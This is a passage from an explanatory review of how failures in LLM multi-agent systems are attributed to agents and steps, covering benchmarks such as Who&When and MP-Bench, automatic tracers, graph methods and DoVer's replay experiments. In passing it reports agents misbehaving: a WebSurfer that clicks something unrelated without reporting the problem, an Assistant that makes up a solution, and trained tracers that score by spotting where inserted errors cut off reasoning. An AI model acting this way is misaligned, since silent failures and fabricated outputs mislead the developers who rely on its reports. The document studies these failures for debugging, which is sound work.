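2. They discussed the doubtful labels as a group until everyone was persuaded, instead of taking a majority vote.
3. Each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed and sometimes redid any that looked inconsistent.

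The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per failure. They spent much of that time following each agent's logic through the trace and revisiting websites. Depending on the expert, 15% to 30% of labels were initially uncertain.

This uncertainty is not surprising, because often several agents had made mistakes, and the guidelines told the experts to "allow for some subjectivity" and be ready to give reasons.

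The discussions probably removed some careless errors, but they also made doubtful labels look as certain as the rest. An automatic method's score drops as much for disagreeing with a doubtful label as for disagreeing with an obvious one. Because only one person labelled each trace in the first round, the whole dataset has no agreement score equivalent to the MAST kappa. The third round is a weaker test of agreement, since a reviewer who can see a colleague's answer may accept one they would probably not have chosen themselves.

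Who&When also contains only failures. It therefore can't show whether the mistakes that the experts blamed are equally common in successful runs.

### A second look at 29 cases

*DoVer*, which tests suspected causes by editing a run and restarting it, re-examined the 30 Magentic-One traces for GAIA questions. It excluded one because its question could be read two ways, and classed the label as uncertain in 14 of the remaining 29, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped.

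| Reason for doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| The team made several attempts, each with its own possible decisive error | 9 |
| Two agents shared the blame | 5 |
| The labelled step contained no clear error | 7 |

One of the runs shows the first two problems. The team made four attempts to find something on a website. The Who&When label assigns the failure to the WebSurfer at step 32, during the first attempt, for not scrolling to the bottom of a page as instructed. In the second attempt, the team tried the site's calendar. The Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and the WebSurfer clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. The third attempt largely repeated the first but ended with a new idea based on patterns in the site's web addresses. The team tried that idea in the fourth attempt, which ended in an error.

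Correcting step 32 might have saved this run, but so might a better decision in a later attempt. Readers could use the earliest-error rule to choose between the two only if they knew which corrections would have worked, and they can only guess.

The fourth attempt ended because a content filter blocked a call to the language model. The case notes record the same kind of error in at least five other runs. In one of them, the label places the cause of failure at step 4, where the *DoVer* researchers saw no obvious mistake, while the filter error came at step 24. That run might have failed without the filter error, but a developer who trusted the label would look for a fault in an agent's behaviour at step 4 and might never check the filter.

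The figure of 14 out of 29 does not necessarily hold for all 184 labels. Magentic-One's traces are long enough for several attempts, whereas the generated teams had at most ten steps. The researchers also noticed the problem while comparing models' answers with the labels, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels that the models' answers didn't match. Still, their notes give specific steps and reasons, so anyone with the traces can check them.

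### MP-Bench: keeping the disagreements

When careful readers disagree, one option is not to require agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In et al.) takes this approach with its benchmark, MP-Bench, which contains 289 runs on GAIA and AssistantBench tasks. Magentic-One produced 169 of the runs, and automatically generated teams produced the other 120.

After interviews and a labelling test, the researchers hired three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI. All three read every run and judged every step independently. For each step they considered wrong, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total, compared with 84 for Who&When.

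Of the steps that at least one specialist flagged, only 16.2% got votes from all three, while 27.8% got two votes and 56.1% got one. MP-Bench keeps all of these steps and ranks those in each run by number of votes. In the castle example from the previous section, all three specialists might flag the searcher's old prices, and one might also flag the planner for not naming the official website. The searcher's step would then rank first, so a developer could investigate it before the planner's.

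In and colleagues treat the disagreements as reasonable differences of view. Some surely are, but others may be oversights, since the Magentic-One runs average 33 steps and a reader can easily miss a mistake. A discussion afterwards might have shown which were oversights, because people tend to concede an oversight and defend a considered view. The Who&When experts held such a discussion but did not keep their separate views, while the MP-Bench annotators, whose separate views are available, did not discuss them.

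A flagged step is also not necessarily a decisive error. The instructions asked the specialists to mark each action as correct or incorrect and to include every repetition of a mistake. A step with three votes was clearly wrong, but correcting it might not have changed the outcome.

In and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are, because a benchmark that accepts only one step gives no credit to a model that names another defensible one. On MP-Bench, each model analysed a run three times, and the researchers combined its answers into a ranking. They scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it placed the steps with the most votes near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the generated teams, where guessing scored 0.31. On Who&When, by contrast, earlier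 models had been close to random at naming the step.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because MP-Bench also used newer models, gave them three tries, and awarded partial credit, any of which could have improved the results. The 29 re-examined cases are a more direct test, because the models and the scoring stayed the same. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones. With so few cases, the percentages are imprecise, but a gap that large suggests that doubtful labels lower the scores. GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the clear cases, so doubtful labels don't fully explain the low scores.

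### Formatting errors

Some failures are much less open to dispute. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one codebase to compare them fairly. One method, AgentVerse, did far worse than the others on a set of general-knowledge questions when it ran on the two smallest Qwen models. The researchers read the logs to find out why.

AgentVerse begins by asking a model to propose a fixed number of agents for the task, in a specific format. The smaller models often got the format wrong, and the run then ended without an answer. With the 14-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues counted how many failures were formatting errors and how many were wrong answers:

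| Question set | Formatting errors | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.34% | 79.66% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 52.89% | 47.11% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 57.44% | 42.56% |

The GPQA figures add up to 102%, so at least one of them is slightly off. On the other two sets, more than half of the failures had nothing to do with whether the agents could answer the question. A developer who saw only the low success rate might have replaced the model or redesigned the team, but one who read the logs could try much simpler fixes, such as accepting small variations in the format or asking the model to try again.

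Other failures are just as easy to recognise but harder to fix. Huang and colleagues also examined OWL, which uses tools such as web search and a document reader. OWL failed on 66% of the GAIA questions. Tool errors accounted for 45.0% of those failures and wrong final answers for 36.7%. More stable tools may fix some of the tool errors, and agents that use the tools better may fix others.

Huang and colleagues suggest that relaxing the format rules could make such systems more reliable, but they did not test this. On MATH, the change could remove at most 57% of AgentVerse's failures. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because some runs that now stop at the formatting step would go on to give a wrong answer. Finding out how many would require rerunning them.

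## Benchmark tests of automatic attribution

The experts who labelled Who&When needed almost half an hour per failure, so researchers have tested whether language models can do this work instead. In these tests, a model reads the trace of a failed run and names an agent and a step. Its score is the share of its choices that match the human labels. A high score doesn't show that correcting the named step would have made the run succeed.

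### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures, which the mall run can illustrate. In that run, the Orchestrator left "relative to the rent" out of its instruction at step 4, the Coder sorted the vendors by revenue at step 5, and the team gave a wrong answer at step 7.

In the simplest procedure, the model gets the question and all seven steps of the trace in one prompt, and replies with an agent, a step number and a reason.

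In step-by-step reading, the model first sees only step 1 and judges whether it contains an error that could hinder the task. If it finds none, it sees steps 1 and 2 and judges step 2, and so on until it finds an error. A model that catches the omission in step 4 would stop there and name the Orchestrator, but one that misses it might stop at step 5 and name the Coder. Because the model never sees later steps, it may stop at an early error that did no harm.

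Binary search splits the trace in half. The model chooses whether the error is more likely to be in steps 1–4 or steps 5–7, then looks only at that half and splits it again. Three choices are enough for the mall run, and seven for a trace of 100 steps. But the model can't recover from a wrong choice. If each choice has an 80% chance of being right, the chance of getting all seven right is 21%.

The three methods also process different amounts of text. Reading a 100-step trace all at once means processing 100 steps. Binary search processes about 200, and step-by-step reading processes up to 5,050 because each call repeats all the earlier steps. On the Magentic-One traces, the methods used averages of about 17,000, 35,000 and 88,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), respectively.

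### What GPT-4o scored in 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the three methods with GPT-4o on both parts of Who&When: the 126 short traces from machine-built teams and the 58 traces from Magentic-One, the hand-crafted system. The table shows the results when the model was also given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Machine-built: agent | Machine-built: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
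|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Reading at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, probably because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour. But it identified the right step in only 12.5% of the machine-built cases, below the 19.1% that Zhang and colleagues report for guessing.

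That baseline looks too high, though. The machine-built traces have 5 to 10 steps, with an average of 8.7 according to Wang and colleagues in *DCFA*, so picking a step uniformly at random would be right at most 13% of the time. Reading the whole trace at once was therefore probably about as good as guessing at random, not worse.

Accuracy also fell as traces got longer. On Magentic-One traces of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in identifying the step. Across all the Magentic-One traces, the method that read the whole trace at once chose a step within five steps of the labeled one 43% of the time. This could save a developer some reading, although a window that wide covers most of a short trace.

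Zhang and colleagues combined the methods by reading the whole trace at once to choose an agent, then going through only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces slightly, to 12.3%, and used about 149,000 tokens per trace.

### Single verdicts and totals

Developers often care more about which agent to work on first than about any single failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how often each agent was blamed across all the Magentic-One failures. The WebSurfer received the most blame from the human annotators and from all three methods. Two of the methods also matched the human labels on the top two agents.

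Totals can be right even when many single verdicts are wrong, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose that 100 failures have these true causes: the WebSurfer 60, the Orchestrator 30 and the Coder 10. A model names the right agent 55% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other two with equal probability. The WebSurfer's expected total is then:

(60 × 0.55) + (30 × 0.225) + (10 × 0.225) = 42

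The same calculation gives about 32 for the Orchestrator and 26 for the Coder. The order is correct, although the gaps have shrunk. More generally, if there are k agents, the model is right with probability a, and it spreads its mistakes evenly, an agent that causes a share p of the failures receives this share of the verdicts:

q = b + (a − b)p, where b = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

As long as a is larger than b, which only requires the model to beat a random guess, a higher p always gives a higher q, so the ranking stays the same on average. But it takes many failures to show the ranking reliably. With only 58 failures in the same proportions, the Orchestrator would rank ahead of the WebSurfer by chance about one time in six.

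Totals mislead when the model's wrong attributions favour one agent. Suppose the Orchestrator caused 50 failures, the WebSurfer 30 and the Coder 20. The model correctly attributes all of the WebSurfer's failures, but also blames the WebSurfer for half of the other agents' failures, because a bad instruction often first becomes visible as a failed search. Its totals are 65 for the WebSurfer, 25 for the Orchestrator and 10 for the Coder. This model is right 65% of the time, more often than the one in the first example, but its totals point the developer to the wrong agent. Collecting more failures would make this ranking look more certain without correcting it.

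Some evidence suggests that real models lean this way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that for one type of system, attribution was right in 53% of failures caused by data-processing agents but only 22% of those caused by web agents. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the 67% overall accuracy they report for the same system, so the difference between them is more informative than their level. If web agents caused 50 failures and data agents caused 30, attribution at those rates would be right for 11 of the web agents' failures and 16 of the data agents'. The number of failures attributed to each type of agent would then depend heavily on which agents were wrongly blamed for the rest.

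The Magentic-One result is weak evidence against this problem, because it covers one system with one worst agent, and a method that always answered "WebSurfer" would have passed. To check whether a model attributes too many failures to particular agents, a developer can label 20 or 30 failures by hand and compare those labels with the model's attributions, agent by agent. Even a correct total doesn't show what to change, since 40 failures by the WebSurfer may have several causes.

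### Numbered steps and clearer instructions

Some of the low scores from 2025 came from miscounting. The original prompt for reading the whole log at once gave the model a log with unnumbered steps and asked for a step number, counting from zero, so a model could find the right mistake and still lose the point.

In *DoVer*, numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces from 6% to 24%, in tests that showed the model the task's correct answer. The researchers made both changes together, so the size of each effect is unknown. Numbering helps the model report what it found. The reminder may partly help it imitate the annotators' habits, which would raise the score without necessarily helping it find more causes.

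Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten earlier methods under one set-up, and their results also suggest that the original prompt limited models' performance. With that prompt, reading the whole trace at once found the labelled step in 2 of the 58 Magentic-One traces with each of three recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, even though it named the right agent more than half the time. A2P (short for "abduct, act, predict"), a more structured prompt that guides the model through causal reasoning, found the step in 12, 12 and 17 traces. It also reads the trace in one pass and uses about the same number of tokens.

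### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

The methods described so far each analyze a single failed run. FAMAS, which Ge, Xie and colleagues published in 2025, instead reruns the failed task many times and compares the traces. It borrows spectrum analysis from conventional debugging, where a line of code is suspicious if it runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones.

Suppose a developer reruns the mall task 20 times, and half succeed. The FileSurfer opens the spreadsheet in all 20 runs, so opening it isn't suspicious. The Coder sorts by revenue alone in nine failures and one success, which makes that action highly suspicious. Agents word the same action differently each time, so FAMAS first reduces each record to an agent, an action and a state.

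The comparison finds events that occur alongside failure, but these may be symptoms rather than causes. For example, the answer "bookshop" would appear in every run that failed in the original way and in no successful run, but it is only the result of an earlier mistake.

In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) list FAMAS's published step accuracy as 23.8% on the machine-built traces and 41.4% on the Magentic-One traces. The second figure is among the highest reported for those traces. But FAMAS uses reruns of the task, which give it more information than methods that use a single trace. A developer can use it only if the system can run the task again and someone can tell which reruns succeeded.

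Another approach is to train only on successful runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a model that learned from 103 such runs by tool-using agents and was tested on failures from the same source and on Who&When. This avoids the laborious task of labelling failures for training, though people still have to label the test cases.

### Trained tracers

A small model trained for attribution might do better than a large general one. AgenTracer-8B is built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers trained it on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces several verdicts on the same trace, each verdict is scored, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Chen and colleagues say the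 training aims to make the model identify both the right agent and the right step.

Without seeing the task's correct answer, AgenTracer-8B identified the right step in 37.3% of machine-built traces and 20.7% of Magentic-One traces. Its agent accuracy was about 64% on both. With the answer, its step accuracy rose to 42.9% on the machine-built traces and stayed at 20.7% on the Magentic-One traces. It did far better than GPT-4o with the original prompts, though later methods using models not trained for attribution have overtaken it. In a separate test of its usefulness, its developers fed its verdicts back to agent teams.

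Many datasets use artificial failures because labelling real ones is slow. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. These labels are much firmer than a reader's opinion because the inserted error did change the outcome. But inserting an error can also leave traces, and a tracer trained on these runs can learn to detect the traces instead of the error.

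Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a giveaway in a set of 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In all but one, the recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error, because the part of the run resumed after the error contained none. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time without using the trace's text, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% after reading the trace.

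Xu and Gao then trained small models on these labels, and the models scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of GPT-4.1 and the other models tested without this training fell by at most 9. The trained models had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which would not help a developer debug a real failure.

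The same weakness can distort comparisons between methods. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that uses only the words of the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier scored higher on inserted errors (66% to 48%) but much lower on natural ones (20% to 55%). AgenTracer's scores on Who&When are more reassuring because the failures there are natural.

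Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, ran small open models over each trace and recorded the models' internal activations at the end of every step. They then trained an even simpler model, a linear classifier, to pick out the labelled step from those activations. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found 47.6% of the labelled steps in machine-built traces, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt on the same model.

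Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that they don't express in their answers. But part of the gap may come from the position of the labeled errors. The classifier learned from Who&When labels, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that these tend to fall early in a run. The classifier could pick up that pattern from the activations, while a prompted model has never seen it. Training a second classifier on step positions alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from the pattern.

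### Graphs built from the trace

A trace lists steps in the order they happened, but an error may pass from step 8 to step 9 and then become visible at step 30. Several methods therefore ask a model to build a graph of which steps depended on which, and then search the graph for the source of the failure.

The method in *DCFA* first lists every step that looks even slightly wrong. It links an earlier step to a later one only if a model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses the graph of these links to propose a decisive error. The method then follows the links in both directions, generates hypothetical corrections, and estimates how much closer each would bring the final answer to the right one.

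In one Magentic-One run, the task was to find the character missing from a program in the obscure language Unlambda. The WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the Orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the Assistant made up a solution at step 12. The method attributed the failure to step 12 because the model predicted that correcting either earlier step would help but not be enough, though nobody reran the system to check this. The method also measures progress by the textual similarity of two answers, which is unreliable when the answer is a single character or number.

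Averaged over six models, this approach reached 44.8% step accuracy on machine-built traces and 20.7% on Magentic-One traces, against 32.3% and 16.7% for the best competing method in the same tests. It uses the correct answer to the task and takes about 300 seconds per trace, compared with 15 seconds for reading the whole trace at once.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* works backwards from the point where the failure becomes visible. A model marks where each error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents keep retrying without progress. It then considers up to four candidates and predicts which repair would have made the run succeed. The reported gains over the previous best step accuracy are 4.4 points on machine-built traces and 3.45 points on the 58 Magentic-One traces, where the gain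 amounts to two more correct answers.

Bakish and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the model by using Claude Opus 5 throughout and changing only how it received the traces. The comparison covers the 125 machine-built traces that the model did not refuse to process.

| What the model reads | Step accuracy | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| The raw log | 46.4% | 58 |
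| The log with consecutive steps by one agent grouped together | 48.8% | 61 |
| A graph that shows what each group of steps took from earlier ones | 52.0% | 65 |
| An adaptive influence graph, in a single prompt | 50.4% | 63 |
| The same adaptive graph, which the model explores with tools | 55.2% | 69 |

The adaptive influence graph method, published in August 2026, uses a model to decide how to divide each trace into actions. The model also links distant steps and notes what passed along each link and what went wrong as a result. A second model checks the graph against the log. The reader then starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, moving the blame to an earlier action only if the original log supports it.

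Going from the simplest method to the full one adds 11 correct traces, and the differences between individual methods are too small to rank them with confidence. Formatting made a much bigger difference to older models. Grouping the log by agent, which adds no new information, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. The full method helped Sonnet 4 most with later mistakes, raising its accuracy from 10.8% to 40.5% for errors at step 5 or beyond. On the Magentic-One traces, the adaptive graph scored 29.3% with Opus 5, the same as the published scores of two earlier methods.

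Building a graph with a model takes extra calls. Luo and colleagues' program, CoLFA, follows the same connections with fewer calls. It starts from the final answer and works back through hand-offs between agents and through distinctive numbers or phrases that reappear. It gives the model those steps in detail, summarises the rest, and replaces repeated text with references. The model then produces a verdict in one call. On Who&When, CoLFA used about 7,000 tokens per trace with the two main models, fewer than reading the raw log, and had the best overall step accuracy of the methods they tested.

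Much of CoLFA's advantage over the original method comes from its instructions. With the original prompt for reading the whole log at once, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 17.4% of the labelled steps in Who&When. It found 37.0% with CoLFA's prompt and the complete steps, and 44.6% when CoLFA also selected and organised the steps. Developers who don't want to build graphs can therefore get much of the benefit from a well-written prompt.

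### Fuller traces and access to the running system

Who&When traces contain what each agent produced but not the exact prompt and history it received, and better reading can't recover that missing information. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. In the castle example, a searcher that reports 2025 prices looks careless if its instruction named 2026, but the fault lies elsewhere if the software cut the year out of the message before the searcher received it.

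The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from Magentic-One, from the algorithm that built the Who&When teams, and from SWE-Agent, a coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Each trace includes every agent's inputs, tools and settings, and comes with software for rerunning the system.

To measure the value of the extra information, Chen and colleagues hid parts of it from a model that could search the trace.

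| What the model could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No settings or system description | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The comparison is clean because the failures and labels stay the same. However, the annotators had the full traces, so some labels may rely on information that was no longer in the model's input. The advice to log the exact input to every model call is still sound, because developers can't reliably reconstruct it later.

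Access to the running system, which let the model also rerun parts of a trace to test possible causes, improved accuracy less. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, meaning the model identified the correct step in about seven more of the 220 failures, and agent accuracy barely changed.

TraceElephant's labels also follow a different rule. They mark the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking account of each agent's job, rather than the earliest decisive error. If the searcher in the castle example reports old prices and the writer is responsible for checking dates, the correct answer is the searcher under the Who&When formula but the writer under TraceElephant's rule. A method could therefore give the same sensible answer on both benchmarks and lose points on one of them.

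### The best scores in late 2026

The best methods now identify the labelled step in slightly more than half of the short machine-built traces and in roughly 30% to 40% of the Magentic-One traces. The RAFFLES method has one model propose a step and others check the proposal against set criteria, while the CHIEF method builds a causal graph.

| Method and model | Right answer shown? | Machine-built: step | Hand-crafted: step | Figures from |
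|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at once, GPT-4o | Yes | 12.5% | 5.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| FAMAS, Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 23.8% | 41.4% | Bakish and colleagues |
| AgenTracer-8B | No | 37.3% | 20.7% | Bakish and colleagues |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 52.0% | 29.3% | Bakish and colleagues |
| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 47.6% | 36.2% | Luo and colleagues |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4% | 32.8% | Luo and colleagues |
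| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 54.8% | 29.3% | Luo and colleagues |
| Adaptive influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | No | 55.2% | 29.3% | Bakish and colleagues |

The top few rows for either set don't show which method is best. The adaptive influence graph was correct on 69 of 125 traces, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 64%. Results on the 58 Magentic-One traces are even more uncertain, and their labels are also more doubtful.

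Tests also differ in whether the attribution method is given the right answer. Having the answer raised GPT-4o's step-by-step score on machine-built traces from 15.3% to 25.5%, but it slightly lowered the score of the adaptive influence graph with Opus 5, to 52.0%. Developers usually have the answer when they test a system but not once the system is in use, so both conditions matter, but their scores should be reported in separate tables.

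Some studies also use different cases. Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested only 28 of the 58 hand-crafted traces, because their percentages fit that number. Their 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 with a plain prompt, which looks like one of the best results available, would then mean 11 correct answers. *DeFA* (2026) combines both parts of Who&When into one score, which mostly reflects the easier machine-built traces.

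Scores on Who&When Pro need to be interpreted with even more care. *DeFA* notes that some of the benchmark's failures have several acceptable answers. *BLADE* (2026) removes the data that would reveal where the errors were inserted, and for one system it accepts any turn by the right agent in the right round. The scoring rule can matter as much as the method. On Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

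Different researchers can get very different scores for the same method on the same traces. CHIEF's published step accuracy on machine-built traces is 52.0%, but Bakish and colleagues got 44.4% from its released code with Opus 5, and Luo and colleagues got 36.5% and 41.3% with two other models. A2P's published score is 47.5%, and Luo and colleagues got similar results, but it averaged 21.0% over six models in the *DCFA* tests. Differences in models and prompts probably explain much of this variation. Developers should therefore try a method on a few dozen failures from their own system before relying on its published score.

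Failures in long traces remain the hardest to attribute. LongRCA, a 2026 benchmark, has 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps, and Luo and colleagues tested methods on it without showing them the correct answer. Reading the whole trace at once with the original prompt found about 1% of the labelled steps. CoLFA did best, at 21.8% with one model and 23.6% with another. It came within five steps of the label in about a third of cases, so a developer who read five steps on either side of its verdict would still miss the labelled error about two times in three.

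## Experiments that replay a failed run with one change

A person or model that names a decisive error from a trace is predicting the outcome of a run that never took place. In the mall example, blaming the Orchestrator's instruction at step 4 means predicting that the team would have answered "restaurant" if the instruction had included "relative to the rent". The trace can't confirm this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished trace cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

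Replay tests the prediction. A developer restores the team to its state just before step 4, adds the missing words and lets the agents continue. The diagnosis gains support if they now answer "restaurant" and loses support if they follow the new instruction and still fail. Not every method tests all the corrections it proposes. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs its proposed repairs when a task has a program that can execute them, but for web-browsing tasks it asks a model to predict the outcome, so those repairs remain untested.

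A model can also agree with others about where a run went wrong without being good at fixing it. Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs and tested every proposed correction by replaying the run. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that the other models chose most often. This was the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth at proposing corrections that worked. The differences in repair were too small to rank the models reliably, but across all 13, agreement and repair scores were only loosely correlated (0.43).

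### Four stages, on one failed run

*DoVer* builds its method around this kind of test. It started with Magentic-One running on GPT-4o. Nobody can restart a run from the published Who&When traces, so *DoVer* reran the same questions and collected new failures.

One question concerns NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day website. The team had to find an entry from the first week of August 2015, work out which Chicago landmark it pointed to, and name the architects. DoVer handled the failed run in four stages:

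1. A model read the trace and marked each step where the team made or revised its plan. Each plan, together with the steps that carried it out, counts as one attempt.
2. For each attempt, the model named a faulty step and agent and gave a reason. In the first attempt, it blamed the WebSurfer for scrolling aimlessly through the archive and missing the right dates.
3. The model wrote an edit. Edits can change only the Orchestrator's plan or its instructions, so this one told the WebSurfer to search the archive for 1–7 August 2015 and look for "city lights" or "horizon".
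4. The software restored the run to the suspected step, inserted the edit and let the team continue. It did this three times to allow for randomness.

The new search led the team to the city of Marquette, then to the explorer Jacques Marquette, the Marquette Building in Chicago, and its architects, Holabird & Roche. The correct answer was "Holabird".

The model that writes the edits is given the correct answer, though its prompt forbids revealing it. Having the answer makes it easier to suggest how the search should proceed. A successful replay therefore shows that the attempt could have been fixed with advice informed by the answer, but not that advice written without it would have worked.

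### How often the edits worked

The researchers tested the failures from both parts of Who&When's Magentic-One questions, more questions from GAIA's easiest level, and GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems. A different team of agents, built with AG2, worked on the mathematics problems.

| Task set | Failed tasks | Tasks with an edit | Edited attempts | Successful reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
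| AssistantBench (Who&When) | 26 | 23 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, all levels (Who&When) | 26 | 25 | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA Level 1 | 26 | 25 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 141 | 198 | 49.0% |

These are success rates for edited attempts, not the share of failed tasks that DoVer fixed. A GAIA question with four attempts contributes twelve reruns, so a few questions where most edits work can raise the average considerably. The mathematics figure also leaves out the 73 failed problems for which the software produced no edit.

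For comparison, the researchers took the 26 failures in the harder GAIA set and tried two methods that start from the final answer. In one, a model criticised the answer and wrote a new one. In the other, the team of agents received the criticism and could use its tools for one more round. Neither method fixed any of the failures. By then the agents had often spent dozens of steps on a wrong approach, and one more round was not enough to start over.

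The comparison favours DoVer because it had about twelve reruns per question, while each of the other methods had one revision. With only 26 failures, a method that rescued 11% of them on average would still rescue none about one time in twenty.

### The four verdicts

DoVer also gives each diagnosis a verdict based on how many of the three reruns succeed, whether the agents followed the edit, and how much closer they came to the answer. To measure progress, a model breaks a human solution into at most five milestones, and GPT-5 judges which ones each run reached.

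| Verdict | Rule | AssistantBench | GAIA, all levels | GAIA Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two reruns succeed | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% |
| Partly validated | Fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the edit and gain about a fifth of the milestones | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the edit but gain less than that | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
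| Inconclusive | Any other result | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% |

A replay that refutes a diagnosis can be very informative. One task was to find when the Tri-Rail train that carried the most passengers on a certain day was due to arrive at Pompano Beach. The diagnosis was that the WebSurfer had failed to find a data file, so the edit told it to open the file. It did so, but the team still failed. The WebSurfer had already opened that file in the original run.

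Other refutations are harder to interpret because the replay tests the diagnosis and the edit together. A correct diagnosis can fail the test if the edit is weak or the run needs two corrections. In the castle run with old prices and a forgotten child, DoVer could refute both diagnoses because correcting one error would leave the other in place.

Another weakness is that the validation rule doesn't require the agents to follow the edit. If they ignore it and happen to succeed twice, the diagnosis still counts as validated.

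The label "partly validated" depends on what counts as progress. In one task, the agents had to find when Apple's stock first passed $50 according to Google Finance. The edit led them to try another data provider, Alpha Vantage, where script errors and the need for an access key stopped them. The researchers counted this as progress towards the right source, but a developer might reasonably object that the task specified Google Finance.

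Between 29% and 67% of the verdicts were inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In these cases, the failure provides little evidence about the diagnosis, though it can provide a good deal about the agents.

### Two missing abilities in the web agent

In one inconclusive case, the team had to find a paper linked at the bottom of an article on the *Universe Today* website, then find a NASA award number in that paper. The edit was an instruction for the WebSurfer to jump straight to the bottom of the page. The WebSurfer had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one screen and never reached the link.

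*DoVer* found this problem repeatedly in the other inconclusive GAIA runs, and also found that the WebSurfer could not process PDF files and returned empty summaries. After the researchers added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and rewrote the PDF handling, three previously inconclusive questions became solvable with edits to the Orchestrator's messages.

This is the most useful result in the study for someone who maintains such a system, because the new tools stay in place after the replay ends. It also shows that a label can mislead. In the older Who&When trace for one of these questions, a human had labeled step 3 as the error. The researchers saw no obvious error there, but noticed that the agents could not open a downloaded PDF at step 24, a problem that rewording an instruction would not have fixed.

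But three questions are a small sample, and they still needed edits after the WebSurfer gained its new abilities. The researchers do not report how the upgraded team performed without edits or whether the changes made it fail any tasks it used to complete.

### Keeping or regenerating the later steps

After correcting a step, an experimenter can keep the later steps as recorded or have the agents generate them again. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) compares the two approaches using a single agent that answers a question through several searches, each of which can depend on the previous one.

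The researchers changed one fact in the documents from a chosen search, let the agent continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. They then tested two methods for finding the corrupted search, both of which repeated a suspected search on clean documents. One method kept all the other search results fixed and asked the agent for a new final answer. The other deleted everything after the repaired search and let the agent continue from there. Both methods started with the earliest search and identified the first one whose repair restored the correct answer as the corrupted search.

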